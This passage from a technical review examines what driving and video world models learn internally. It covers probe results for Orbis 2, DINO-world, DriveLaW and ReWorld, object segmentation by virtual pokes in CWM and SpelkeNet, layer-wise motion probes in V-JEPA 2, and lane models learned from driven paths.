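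The lower level works at ten frames per second on a detail code from a tokenizer trained to reconstruct pixels. It takes five past frames and the upper level's forecast, and generates the five frames that cover that half second. The upper level supplies the coarse layout, and the lower level adds texture and small movements.

### Six models, one linear layer

The probe scores for Orbis 2 come from its upper level. The probe is the single linear layer described earlier, which sorts patches of Cityscapes images into 19 classes while the predictor stays frozen. Mittal and colleagues left the slots for past frames empty and put the same still image into every slot for a predicted frame. They took the last slot's representation from the fourth block before the end, or from the second block before the end for the smaller models in their design study. They trained the linear layer for 100 passes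 through the labelled training images and tested it on the validation images.

The team also trained a linear probe to estimate distances on KITTI, and measured how quickly the generated video got worse. The Fréchet video distance (FVD) compares the statistics of generated and real videos, and is lower when the generated videos are more realistic. The FVD-slope is the rate at which FVD grows over four successive four-second stretches.

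| Model | Segmentation (mIoU, %) | Depth error (m, lower is better) | FVD-slope (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | 35.8 | 5.72 | 93.9 |
| Vista | 39.8 | 4.88 | 434.7 |
| Cosmos-v2.5 | 43.2 | 6.38 | 189.3 |
| GEM | 45.8 | 4.37 | 258.0 |
| Orbis | 52.4 | 4.32 | 99.7 |
| Orbis 2 | 58.3 | 4.16 | 46.5 |

A model's segmentation score has little to do with how realistic its videos look. Cosmos-v2.5, a general video model from NVIDIA, generates more realistic video than Orbis 2 on the nuPlan driving dataset (an FVD of 67.7 against 99.0), but its segmentation score is 15 points lower.

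The table gives weaker evidence about why one model beats another. Vista and GEM both started from a general video generator and then received further training on driving. Epona learned only from two driving datasets, and Cosmos-v2.5 is about twice the size of Orbis 2. Several of the rivals also work at higher resolution. Mittal and colleagues name the probed block only for their own models, and a badly chosen block could lower a rival's score by many points. Even the change from Orbis to Orbis 2 combines more video, a larger network, a second level and a different training method.

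The two Freiburg models have the two highest scores, and both use a tokenizer that learned from DINOv2.

### Good on pavements, poor on trains

The class scores show where Orbis 2 differs from DINOv2 and what its predictor adds to its tokenizer. These are some of the 19 classes, with IoU in per cent:

| Class | DINOv2 | Tokenizer | Predictor | Predictor minus tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 94.9 | 95.3 | 95.9 | +0.6 |
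| Sidewalk | 66.6 | 67.6 | 71.0 | +3.4 |
| Car | 84.3 | 85.0 | 86.4 | +1.4 |
| Person | 54.2 | 53.0 | 52.7 | −0.3 |
| Rider | 34.0 | 28.1 | 28.2 | +0.1 |
| Bicycle | 54.6 | 52.9 | 53.1 | +0.2 |
| Truck | 70.3 | 67.0 | 67.1 | +0.1 |
| Bus | 77.8 | 63.4 | 69.5 | +6.1 |
| Train | 70.6 | 48.5 | 50.0 | +1.5 |
| Pole | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.5 | +1.8 |
| All 19 classes | 60.0 | 57.2 | 58.3 | +1.1 |

Orbis 2 scores higher than DINOv2 on common classes, including sidewalk by 4.4 points and car by 2.1, but lower on rare ones, by 8.3 points on buses and 20.6 on trains. The losses arise in the tokenizer, which compresses DINOv2's 768 numbers per patch into 16, discarding some information. Losing information about trains matters little overall because they rarely appear in driving video. The predictor then recovers some of the loss on buses.

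Buses and sidewalks together account for almost half of the predictor's total gain over the tokenizer. The bus gain may be partly luck, since a handful of vehicles can probably move that score by several points. The sidewalk gain is more interesting because sidewalks are common and hard to tell from road by texture alone, so a network has to use the wider layout of the street.

Prediction training did not improve the probe's results for pedestrians and cyclists. If prediction mainly teaches a network to separate things by how they move, these classes should have been among the first to improve. But the probe used still images, so it could not detect any information that the predictor extracts from motion.

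### Where the segmentation comes from

The tokenizer does not predict frames, yet a probe on it alone reaches 57.2%, which would put it ahead of all five rivals. Mittal and colleagues also tested a predictor trained only by teacher forcing, the simplest form of next-frame prediction. It scored 55.0%, so this training made the classes slightly harder to read than they were from the tokenizer. The predictor beat the tokenizer only when its training included diffusion forcing.

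This comparison measures what changes between the code and the predictor's late layers, but it doesn't include a predictor with random weights on the same trained tokenizer. Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits that random layers can make information easier to read, so such a predictor might match part of the 1.1-point gain. It might also score far below 57.2%. In that case, training would contribute more than 1.1 points, because the predictor would have learned to preserve class information through many layers.

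Prediction made depth easier to read, even where it made classes harder to read. The tokenizer's depth error was 4.57 metres; teacher forcing alone cut it to 4.36, and the full training cut it to 4.16. This fits the lidar results, where geometry was easier to read than categories.

A smaller design study varied the code itself. All the models in it had roughly the same number of weights:

| Model in the design study | Code | Frames per second | mIoU (%) |
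|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Detail | 10 | 32.7 |
| One level | Abstract | 10 | 47.9 |
| Upper of two levels | Detail | 2 | 41.0 |
| Upper of two levels | Abstract | 10 | 49.3 |
| Upper of two levels | Abstract | 2 | 49.4 |

In the first two rows, switching the tokenizer from pixel reconstruction to DINOv2 features raised the score by 15.2 points, far more than prediction added to the tokenizer's score in the full model. This is the strongest evidence that Orbis 2 inherits most of its segmentation ability. The study doesn't include a probe on the detail code alone, so it can't show whether the 32.7% came from prediction or was already in that code.

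Even the detail code wasn't trained from scratch, because both encoders began with the weights of a masked autoencoder, a network that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images. An experiment could answer the question directly by training a predictor on a code learned without any other image network, then probing the code and the predictor separately. None of the Orbis 2 experiments does this.

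Prediction may still contribute, judging by the rows with different frame rates. With the detail code, the model that predicted half a second ahead scored 8.3 points higher than the one that predicted a tenth of a second ahead, even though it had only about half as many weights because it shared the total with a lower level. With the abstract code, changing the frame rate of the upper level made almost no difference (49.4% against 49.3%).

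A plausible explanation is that a model can predict a tenth of a second ahead mostly by copying and shifting its input, while recognizing what is in the scene helps it predict half a second ahead. If the code already contains the classes, predicting further ahead adds little. The two detail models also differ in whether they have a second level, and possibly in how the team trained them, so the evidence is only suggestive.

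The lower levels in the study scored only 25.5% to 32.0%, because they received the coarse layout from above and had little need to infer it again. Mittal and colleagues give much the same explanation.

Mousakhan and colleagues write of the first Orbis that "All implicit perception is learned directly from the presented videos." They were contrasting it with models that also train on estimated depth, and the statement is fair in that sense. But half of the model's latent code came from a tokenizer that learned from DINOv2, and both of its encoders began as masked autoencoders, so the statement isn't evidence that 280 hours of driving video taught the model its categories.

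### A video model without DINOv2 in its code

In *VaViM and VaVAM*, Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues (2025) built a driving model whose tokenizer learned only to compress and reconstruct images. The tokenizer turns each image into codes from a vocabulary of 16,384, and VaViM predicts these codes one after another, much as a language model predicts words. They trained VaViM on more than 1,700 hours of driving video from YouTube and added other driving data for a fine-tuned version.

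VaViM's middle layer was tested with Hummingbird, a method that labels each patch by looking up similar patches in annotated images instead of training a classifier. On Cityscapes, the three sizes of VaViM had segmentation scores between 17.9% and 21.2%, while the base version of DINOv2 scored 43.4%. The largest VaViM generated the most realistic frames but had the lowest segmentation score of the three.

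This agrees with the Orbis 2 design study's finding that pixel codes lead to much weaker segmentation. The size of the gap is harder to trust, because a larger version of DINOv2 scored only 13.0% in the same test, less than any VaViM. That score is not a plausible measure of how much its features encode about streets. Similarity lookup seems to depend heavily on how a network scales and arranges its features.

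The same network can score very differently depending on the readout. The base version of DINOv2 scores 43.4% on Cityscapes with Hummingbird, 60.0% with the linear probe of Mittal and colleagues, and 68.6% with another linear layer in the DINO-world study discussed below. With a larger decoder, *DINO-Foresight* (2024) reports 72.1% from the last layer and 77.0% from four layers together. Image resolution and other settings also differ between these tests. A gap such as 58% versus 55% between two models therefore means little unless the same people measured both in the same way.

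### DINO-world predicts the features themselves

DINO-world's categories come from DINOv2, which Baldassarre and colleagues kept frozen while they trained a 1.1-billion-parameter predictor to output the DINOv2 features of a future frame. The training data was about 66 million web videos of all kinds, so only part of it could have shown traffic.

They trained a linear classifier on the features of present frames and applied it unchanged to the predicted features. The test therefore reads the model's output and not its intermediate layers. The scores are mIoU on Cityscapes, in per cent:

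| Method | Present frame | About 0.2 s ahead | 0.5 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the features of the last frame | 68.6 | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Generate pixels with Cosmos, then apply DINOv2 | 68.6 | 55.6 | 45.9 |
| DINO-world | 68.6 | 64.7 | 55.1 |
| DINO-Foresight | 66.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 |

The row for copying shows that half a second of scene change lowers the score by 28.9 points. DINO-world's prediction recovers 15.4 of them, which is a real achievement, but it measures the predictor's ability to move existing categories to the right places. DINO-Foresight, which predicts features from several layers of DINOv2 and learned only from driving video, does slightly better at half a second.

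Baldassarre and colleagues also compared encoders in shorter training runs. For predictions half a second ahead, DINOv2 gave 53.2%, SigLIP 2 (an image network trained on pictures with captions) gave 50.5%, and the tokenizer of an image generator gave 13.0%. The last figure shows that a good predictor can't make up for an encoding without readable categories, at least when a linear layer reads them from the output. The predictor's intermediate layers may still have contained more category information.

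In a second swap, a predictor trained on Something-Something V2, a collection of clips of people handling objects, reached 44.9% on street scenes, compared with 45.6% for one trained on Cityscapes itself. If learning the classes depended on predicting traffic, the gap should have been much larger. DINOv2 therefore seems to supply the classes, while the predictor mainly supplies movement.

Most patches keep the same class from one moment to the next, so an average over the whole image can hide how hard it is to predict movement. In *JEPAhead*, Petrini, Pincinato and colleagues (2026) scored the changing patches separately. They adapted the predictor of V-JEPA, a video network trained to predict the features of hidden regions, to forecast up to four seconds of simulated driving. On patches whose class changed, a fixed linear probe scored 16% mIoU on the predicted features and 13% on features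 copied from the last frame. Prediction helps on these patches too, but only a little, and both scores are poor.

### Diffusion forcing and stable rollouts

Training Orbis 2 with diffusion forcing alone gave a segmentation score of 58.0%, three points higher than with teacher forcing alone. A final round of teacher forcing added 0.3 points and made the rollouts more stable, so the team uses diffusion forcing first and then teacher forcing.

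Mittal and colleagues also probed every block of a predictor trained on the detail code. Diffusion forcing improved segmentation and depth at every block, not only those near the output. They published no per-block results for the upper level, which uses the abstract code, so it is unknown where in the final model the classes are easiest to read.

Nobody has established why diffusion forcing helps. The team suggests that varying the noise works like adding training data, and that it mixes several related tasks, from cleaning up a frame to forecasting one. Part of the difference may also come from the probe, which removes the past frames, because a predictor trained by diffusion forcing was trained on more clips in which the past is mostly noise.

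The Orbis 2 paper also argues that models with better representations produce more stable rollouts. Orbis 2 has the best segmentation score and the lowest FVD-slope, where a lower slope means more stable rollouts. But the comparison covers only six models, and Epona breaks the pattern, with the lowest segmentation score and the second-lowest FVD-slope. The rank correlation between the two measures, which would be 1 if they ranked the models in the same order, is only about 0.37 across all six models and rises to 0.9 without Epona. Epona may be a special case because it trained on nuPlan, which the rollout test also uses, but a pattern that depends on leaving out one model in six is fragile.

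Within the design study, the link is looser still:

- The two-level model with an abstract code at ten frames per second had an upper level that scored 49.3%, practically the best result, but it had the worst FVD-slope of all (137.1). Its generated traffic gradually came to a stop.
- Widening the abstract code from 16 to 32 numbers raised the segmentation score from 49.4% to 50.5% and made rollouts less stable.
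- Adding diffusion forcing to teacher forcing cut the FVD-slope from 107.2 to 47.9, while segmentation improved by only 1.4 points.

Good class information and stable rollouts seem to share some causes, such as an abstract code and diffusion forcing, but this doesn't show that either one causes the other.

### What the 19 classes leave out

The 19 Cityscapes classes treat lane markings as part of the road, so Orbis 2 could reach 95.9% on road without representing them. The scores also don't measure whether a model can tell individual vehicles apart.

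Adding lane labels to the same probe might not help much. Each patch covers 64 pixels of the original image's width, far more than the width of most painted lines. Poles, which are also long and thin, are the existing class most similar to lane lines, and they score 18.5% with Orbis 2 and 17.5% with DINOv2. A low score on lanes could therefore reflect the coarse grid as much as the model. A fair test would need a finer grid or a target that the probe can predict from each patch, such as the distance to the nearest lane line on the left.

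The evidence on lanes so far consists of pictures. Bartoccioni and colleagues show colour maps of VaViM's principal components in which road markings and cars form visible groups.

*DriveLaW*, a paper from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi, reports that lane markings, among other things, blur when its video model generates fast driving. To reduce the blur, the method finds areas with fine detail during generation and adds noise to them again so that the model redraws them, which lowered the FVD from 102.1 to 81.3. The blurring fits the expectation that a prediction loss gives little weight to thin lines, but it is also partly due to DriveLaW's tokenizer, which compresses video unusually strongly.

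### Planning from the inside of a video model

DriveLaW's main purpose is to plan the car's path. Its video network has two billion weights and began as LTX-Video, a general video generator. The system stores the representation from every block during the first of the steps that turn noise into video. A planner with 133 million weights then uses these representations to generate a path for the next four seconds. The future frames are still pure noise at that point, so the planner uses what the network has computed about the scene before generating any details.

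The test, NAVSIM, scores each planned path in recorded scenes:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, DAC whether it stays on the drivable area, EP its progress, TTC whether it keeps enough time before a possible collision, and C comfort. A path that leaves the road scores zero overall, whatever its other scores.

DriveLaW scored 89.1 out of 100. With the same type of planner, features from a vision-language model gave 86.5 and features from a network built for top-down views gave 84.1. Those networks differ from DriveLaW's video model in many ways, including their training data, so the comparison is only weak evidence that learning to predict video helps.

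Varying the amount of driving video is more informative. The planner scored 85.9 without driving video and 89.1 with 7.6 million clips. The largest improvement was in staying on the drivable area, which rose from 93.8 to 97.1, cutting failures roughly in half. This suggests that predicting driving video taught the network something about where the road is. The evidence is indirect, because the paper shows only colour maps of the features and no segmentation probe.

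*DriveLaW* also contradicts itself on whether training the planner changes the video network. The main text states that this training updates both networks, but the appendix states that gradients don't pass between them. If the main text is right, the video network's features come partly from training the planner on recorded human driving and partly from video prediction.

The score fell to 86.9 with features from the fifth step instead of the first, and to 23.2 with features from the tenth, close to the 20.6 of a car that keeps its speed. According to the paper, this happens because later steps fill the representation with visual detail that is useless for planning. The steep drop at the tenth step might also mean that training failed in that run.

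In *ReWorld*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attached a small output to block 8 of the video network's 28 blocks and trained it on the same target as the final output, so that this intermediate block also had to predict the future. This lowered the FVD from 81.3 to 78.9. Exaggerating the difference between the early and final predictions during generation lowered it further, to 61.9.

They also trained models from scratch to compare this with borrowing features from other networks. Pulling the intermediate layers towards DINOv2 features improved the FVD from 304.1 to 295.9, while their own method improved it to 270.4. Pulling them towards V-JEPA 2 features worsened it to 331.6. DINOv2 features may therefore matter more as the prediction target, as in Orbis 2, than as an extra target for the intermediate layers.

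ReWorld raised the planning score from 89.1 to 90.4 through two changes. One trains the planner to retain information from the video network, and the other pushes its paths away from similar ones that scored badly in simulation. The change to block 8 apparently didn't contribute, because the planning stages start from the DriveLaW checkpoint, according to the paper.

The probe in this study tested action recognition on UCF-101, a set of short clips of human actions such as playing sports. Accuracy was 68.3% for DriveLaW's video network, 71.7% with the added loss at block 8 and 80.2% after the full training. The first planning stage leaves the video network frozen, so if the later stages did start from DriveLaW, the whole rise from 68.3% to 80.2% came from the last stage. That stage trained the network on driven paths and simulator scores, with no video prediction in its loss.

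## Objects and motion inside general video predictors

The probes on Orbis 2 used labels and still images, so they can't show whether a video model separates one car from the next or how it represents a car's movement. Two lines of research on general video, most of it unrelated to driving, help answer these questions. A group at Stanford University gets object outlines from a video predictor without segmentation labels by making one small part of an image move and recording what moves along with it in the prediction. Researchers at Meta and several universities have traced information about movement through two large video networks, layer by layer.

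### Objects as things that move together

The Stanford group works with the idea of a Spelke object, named after the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who studied how infants group what they see into objects. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022) give an exact definition that doesn't depend on categories in *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference*. Two pieces of material belong to the same object if, whenever an action keeps one moving, the other barely moves relative to it.

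Finding such objects by watching real video is difficult because most things stand still most of the time. In the training method of Chen and colleagues, two points probably belong to different objects if only one of them moves, but the pair provides no information if neither moves. Two parked cars therefore give the method no evidence of where one ends and the other begins until one of them drives off.

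In *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling*, Bear, Feigelis and colleagues (2023) train a network to predict video. They then give it a still image with an artificial hint of movement and measure what moves in the prediction. The method, counterfactual world modeling (CWM), is called counterfactual because the movement never happened.

### Moving one patch

During training, CWM's network receives one complete video frame and about 1% of the patches of a later frame. It learns to predict the missing pixels by minimising the squared error of its predictions. If a visible patch shows part of a horse in a new position, the network can reduce its error by shifting the whole horse by the same amount. To do this well, it has to distinguish the horse from the background. After training, a few patches can control the movement in the whole predicted frame.

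To outline a van in a still image, a researcher would

1. choose a patch on the van, such as part of a door;
2. create a second frame that is blank except for this patch, copied a few pixels to the right;
3. let the network fill in the rest of the second frame;
4. measure how far each pixel has moved between the image and the prediction (the optical flow), and take the pixels that moved as the segment.

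If the network has learned that a van's door moves with the rest of the van, the whole van shifts in the output and the road behind it stays still. This test uses no segmentation labels, because the researcher only changes the input and compares the output with the original image.

If a bicycle leans against the van and only one patch of the van is moved, the network may predict that both objects move. Bear and colleagues therefore also copy some patches to their original positions to mark those parts as still. Holding a patch of the bicycle in place should then leave only the van moving. They report that a few such patches are usually enough, even in complex scenes.

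Camera movement causes a more basic ambiguity. If a patch shifts to the right, the camera may have turned left, in which case the whole image should shift and the segment would cover everything. To prevent this, Bear and colleagues trained a version that also receives measurements of the camera's motion, and set these to zero when looking for objects. The predicted movement was then almost always limited to objects. This correction would be essential for driving video, in which the camera moves most of the time. Many driving world models already take the car's planned actions as input, so a researcher could probably set that input to represent a stationary car.

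*Understanding Physical Dynamics with Counterfactual World Modeling* (Venkatesh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the segments produced by counterfactual world modeling (CWM) on COCO, a collection of labelled everyday photographs. A detector trained on CWM's segments reached an average precision of 8.2%, compared with 8.4% for CutLER, a leading method that extracts segments from the image network DINO, and 4.3% for FreeSOLO, another unsupervised method. All three scores are low. COCO's annotators did not define objects by how they move, which probably lowered CWM's score.

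The same procedure failed on VideoMAE, a network that learns by filling in randomly hidden parts of a whole clip. Even a version with CWM's patch size and number of frames produced blurry predictions without accurate object movement. The procedure therefore depends on how CWM hides patches during training. A driving model that has never received single patches of a future frame might also fail this test, but that would be weak evidence that it doesn't represent objects.

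### SpelkeNet

CWM produces only one prediction for each input. If a patch on someone's hand moves, the arm may move alone or the whole person may step aside, and a network trained on squared error blends the two outcomes into a blur. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* introduces SpelkeNet, a network with seven billion weights that samples several possible outcomes. It predicts a map of movements, whereas CWM predicts pixels. It works much like a language model, with tokens that represent image patches and movements. A token before each patch gives its location, so the network can fill in the map in any order.

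For a "virtual poke", the researcher adds a token for a movement at one location and another stating that the camera is still. SpelkeNet then samples the movement everywhere else. After several pokes in different directions, each pixel u receives the score

s(u) = (1/R) Σ_r f_r · m_r(u)

where R is the number of pokes, f_r is the r-th poke and m_r(u) is the average predicted movement of the pixel after that poke.

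If a researcher pokes a van to the right, (1, 0), and then to the left, (−1, 0), and SpelkeNet predicts that the van will follow both times, the van's pixels score (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The road stays still and scores 0. A nearby cyclist predicted to ride to the right in both cases scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Averaging over opposite pokes thus removes motion that doesn't depend on the poke. An automatic threshold then separates the van from everything else.

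SpelkeNet can also estimate how likely each location is to move. This probability is high for movable things and low for walls and floors, so it shows where to poke when nobody has pointed to an object.

The group built SpelkeBench, a benchmark of 500 images in which only movable objects count, which excludes even fixed objects such as traffic signs. In the main test, each method received one point on an object and had to outline the whole object. The mIoU here is averaged over objects instead of classes, and recall is the share of objects found, averaged over several overlap thresholds.

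| Method | mIoU (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (large) | 49.3 | 25.2 |
| CWM | 48.1 | 32.7 |
| SAM2 | 62.3 | 48.2 |
| SpelkeNet | 68.1 | 54.1 |

SpelkeNet did better than SAM2, a model trained on labelled segments, but the benchmark uses SpelkeNet's own definition of an object. SAM2 often outlines printed logos or parts of objects, which count as errors under that definition but may be useful for other purposes.

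DINOv2 tends to merge objects of the same category. Orbis 2 may also merge the cars in a parked row, since its tokenizer was trained to imitate DINOv2.

The results are more mixed when a method has to find all the objects by itself. SAM2 had higher recall than SpelkeNet (62% against 46%) and higher mIoU (68% against 57%). But it produced many more segments that matched no object, so its precision was only 11%, compared with SpelkeNet's 35%.

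SpelkeNet learned to predict movements between frames, which SEA-RAFT, an existing network, had calculated from the video. Its results therefore don't come from predicting raw video alone. The calculated movements aren't object labels, but they make the boundaries of moving objects much easier to find.

In *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*, Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2026) tested how much training with movement tokens matters. Their model, PSI, reached 68.1% mIoU, the same as SpelkeNet, while a version trained without the tokens reached 57.6%. The lower figure is the better estimate of what a network can learn about objects from predicting images, and it is still above DINOv2's score. The same comparison gives CWM 33.4%, which contradicts the 48.1% in the paper's main results. The 33.4% is probably a copying error, because the main results list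 exactly that score for another method.

Their other tests suggest that the number of pokes matters more than the size of the network. Increasing the number of pokes from one to eight raised the mIoU from 58.7% to 67.9%, while increasing the number of weights from 100 million to seven billion raised it from 61.7% to 68.0%.

According to *FlowBench* (2026), related models now match or beat the best existing methods at estimating movement without supervised training on that task, even when they learn only from what a single child saw. Later versions may therefore not need a network like SEA-RAFT.

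The pokes change the input rather than an intermediate layer. They show that the predicted movement largely follows object boundaries, which a probe on a frozen network can't show. But they don't establish in which layer the network separates the objects, or whether it does so before the poke arrives.

### Applying the definition to a street

By this definition, a parked car counts as an object even though it isn't moving, because all of its parts would move together if it drove away, and the car behind it would stay where it is. A network that has learned from enough cars pulling out could predict this from a still image, so pokes should be able to split a row of parked cars into individual vehicles. This paragraph's claims are inferred from the definition and are not results from these papers.

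Some segments would differ from the usual labels. A cyclist and their bicycle usually move together, so they would often form one object, although Cityscapes puts them in two classes. A truck and its trailer would also form one object while coupled.

A lane marking doesn't count as an object because it never moves separately from the road. Even with an accurate predictor, a poke on a lane line will move either nothing or the whole road surface. The lane has no physical edge that movement could reveal, and the road isn't a movable object either.

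The method also doesn't name the objects it finds. SpelkeNet's response to a poke might help sort them, because in examples from *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, rigid things such as laptops respond evenly while cloth moves mostly near the poke. A car should respond more evenly than a pedestrian, but the paper presents this only as a direction for future work.

### Where movement appears in the layers

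In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for information about movement in the intermediate layers of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. Both networks learn by filling in hidden parts of a video. V-JEPA 2 predicts the features of those parts, and VideoMAE-v2 reconstructs their pixels.

A linear probe was trained on every layer to distinguish possible from impossible videos. In the impossible ones, an object might vanish, change shape or suddenly reverse its path. Each impossible video has a possible counterpart that differs only at a single breakpoint, so colour and texture are of little help.

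In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near chance (50%) until about a third of the way through the network. It then rose sharply to 85–95%, peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but the smaller versions did not reliably. A probe for detecting shuffled frames also showed the jump, but probes for counting objects and recognising image categories did not, so the jump seems specific to tasks that depend on the order of events.

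Joseph and colleagues suggest that the last layers serve the training task and no longer need to preserve information about individual objects. If driving models behave similarly, a probe near the output, like the one on Orbis 2, could miss information about movement that is easier to read from the middle layers.

One study separated speed from direction using 392 short generated videos of a single ball rolling across a plain floor, seen from directly above. Linear probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. Before that point, each patch contained only a fragment of the information about direction. After it, a single patch was often enough to recover the direction, and a probe trained on one half of the image started to work on the other half.

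The jump coincides with the appearance of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that combine information from different patches) that focus on nearby patches and moments. Blocking attention between nearby moments in these layers reduced accuracy at distinguishing possible and impossible videos from 78.3% to 51.9%, but reduced accuracy at classifying photographs only from 33.7% to 30.3%. This is good evidence that the network builds its information about movement in these layers, and that later layers don't recover it another way.

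### Shared layers but separate directions

If a network worked like a physics engine, it might store each object's direction of motion once and reuse it to judge whether a video is possible. Joseph and colleagues tested this by comparing the parts of the representation used by probes for motion direction and for whether a video is possible. For each variable, they trained a linear probe, removed the vector directions it used, and trained another on what remained, repeating this until probes could recover little about the variable. Together, the removed directions form a subspace for that variable.

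In the large V-JEPA 2, each layer's representation has 1,024 dimensions. At layer 16, the subspace for the ball's direction has 128 of them, and it contains 12.2% of the subspace for possible versus impossible videos. Two unrelated subspaces would overlap about as much by chance:

expected overlap = 128 / 1,024 = 12.5%

The overlap with the subspace for speed was also at chance level. The average angles were 69° to 75° for direction and 80° to 83° for speed, where 90° would mean no overlap. The paper concludes that the network uses the same attention heads to build separate, task-specific representations instead of reusing a shared variable for direction.

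The evidence against a shared representation within a layer is strong, but the network may still use direction to calculate whether a video is possible. A sudden reversal is a change of direction, and a nonlinear calculation could take direction as input and write its result into unrelated dimensions. The subspaces for direction and possibility would then be nearly perpendicular even though the second depends on the first. To test this, researchers could remove the direction subspace in an early layer and check whether possible and impossible videos become harder to tell apart in later layers.

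The researchers also tried to change the ball's direction in the network's representation to the same target direction for every video. They checked the result with a separate probe trained on other videos. Before the change, this probe's reading was on average 82.9° from the target. Changing the dimensions used by one to five probes still left an error of more than 50°, while using 20 probes reduced it to 11.9°. The experiment doesn't show that the network uses the altered direction, because it measured the probe's reading and not the network's own predictions.

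*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests with other videos and more networks, including LTX-Video, the generator that DriveLaW's video model started from. Information about physical plausibility was weakest in the early layers and generally easiest to read from the middle onwards. It didn't always fall towards the output. On one benchmark, V-JEPA 2 was most accurate at its last layer. The tests covered only four depths per network, too few to confirm a jump a third of the way through.

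The results also depended heavily on the probe. On pairs of similar videos with opposite answers, a linear probe on the original V-JEPA got both answers right for 47.5% of the pairs. A larger probe that could compare patches and moments got both right for 95.0%. Even if the larger probe learned part of the task itself, the gap suggests that a linear probe can miss a lot of information about movement.

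### Looking for a "car variable"

Joseph and colleagues found that information about an object's movement had no fixed location in the network. It was spread over many patches and dozens of dimensions, and different tasks relied on different parts of it. Their results suggest that searching a driving model for a small set of numbers that hold each car's position, speed and direction could fail, even if the model represents movement well.

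Removing a single direction that encodes a car's movement may leave the predictions unchanged because dozens of other dimensions still encode it, so removing a whole subspace is a better test of whether the predictions depend on that movement.

A linear probe can still easily read the class "car", as in Orbis 2, because it needs only one combination of numbers that works. Many other combinations may carry the same information. The study didn't test object categories, so the network could represent a car's class more compactly than its movement.

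Another option is to look for relations between patches. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) trains a probe to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. In the notation of *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026), a simple version computes

s(x, y) = xᵀ W y + b

where x and y are the feature vectors of the two patches, and W and b are learned from labelled pairs. With this kind of probe on DINOv2, the 2025 paper could tell overlapping deer apart and link separate visible parts of the same deer. As its title says, the 2026 paper finds that this grouping reaches only a limited distance across the image. The front and rear of a nearby truck might therefore be hard to link. Both papers study networks trained on still images, but the same probe would be a natural test of whether a driving model separates neighbouring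 cars without having a variable for each one.

### From rolling balls to traffic

The ball videos are far simpler than traffic. They contain one object, last two thirds of a second and come from a fixed camera. With only one ball, a network can spread the direction of motion over the whole image without ambiguity about which object is moving. On a road with cars going both ways, it has to represent which car is moving in which direction. This could require a representation closer to one slot per object, which a test with a single ball can't reveal.

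Joseph and colleagues repeated part of the study on CLEVRER, a set of simulated videos in which several simple objects move and collide. Direction again became easier to read about a third of the way through the network. But the probes for individual objects explained at most about a third of the variance in velocity, compared with 97% of the variance in direction for the single ball. The study therefore provides much less evidence about how the network distinguishes the objects' movements than about where direction becomes easier to read.

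The ball videos and the fixed views in CLEVRER don't test whether a network can account for the motion of the car carrying the camera, a problem that arose in Deep Tracking once its scanner was on a moving car. The authors also warn that video generators may organise movement differently from the two networks they studied.

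## Lanes and street connections learned from records of movement

Neither pokes nor Cityscapes labels can show whether a video model represents lanes. Records of where cars drive are a more promising source of evidence, because a lane depends largely on how drivers use the road. *PseudoMapTrainer* (2025), which trains networks to map roads without ready-made maps, describes lane centrelines as "imaginary lines" that its segmentation of the road surface can't provide. The paper suggests deriving them from the paths cars take, although these also include overtaking.

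Some networks train on paths that vehicles have driven and output lanes directly. Others learn only to predict the next turn on a route through a city, so any street map they learn has to be in their hidden layers.

### Every lane from one path at a time

In *Learning a Directional Soft Lane Affordance Model for Road Scenes Using Self-Supervision*, Karlsson and Sjoberg (2020) trained a network to output all the lanes at a junction, although each training example shows only one path through it. The network's input is a view from above with two layers of 256 × 256 cells, one marking the drivable area and the other marking the painted lines. For each cell of a coarser grid, the network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether the cell belongs to a lane, and up to three directions of travel.

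The input therefore contains the road and the markings, but the network has to learn how the road divides into lanes, which way traffic flows in each, and how lanes continue across a junction.

A path that turns left leaves every other lane unmarked, so an ordinary loss would teach the network that those lanes don't exist. Karlsson and Sjoberg count the cells on the path a second time, with a much higher weight:

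L = Σ_all (y − ŷ)² + αβ Σ_path (y − ŷ)²

Here y is the network's score for a cell, and ŷ is 1 on the path and 0 elsewhere. β is the number of cells in the grid divided by the number on the path, and α sets the extra weight.

Suppose a quarter of the paths through a certain layout cross a given cell, and nothing in the input shows which way the driver will go. Without the second term, the loss is lowest when the network gives the cell a score of 0.25. If each path covers 5% of the grid, β is 20, and with α = 100 the best score rises above 0.99. A cell that no path crosses still gets 0. Every lane that drivers use can therefore appear in the output, even though no single example shows them all. But a cell crossed by only one path in a hundred gets 0.95, so a few drivers who cut a corner could create a false lane.

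Direction needs a different treatment, because averaging a northbound path and an eastbound one would give northeast, where nobody drives. The network instead outputs a mixture of three bell-shaped curves wrapped around a circle:

p(θ) = Σ_m w_m exp(b_m cos(θ − μ_m)) / (2π I₀(b_m))

Each curve has a central direction μ_m, a sharpness b_m and a weight w_m, and the function I₀ makes each curve's probabilities add up to 1. In cells on the path only, training compares this mixture with a narrow curve around the path's direction. Where two paths cross, the mixture can have two separate peaks.

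Karlsson and Sjoberg drew the 75 paths by hand on 13 artificial road layouts rather than recording them from cars. They rotated and warped the examples at random so that the network never received the same one twice, then tested it on eight new layouts where they had marked all the feasible lanes. Raising α from 1 to 100 reduced the lane error (cross-entropy) on the new layouts from 0.362 to 0.297. Their best network reached 0.292, close to its 0.264 on the training layouts.

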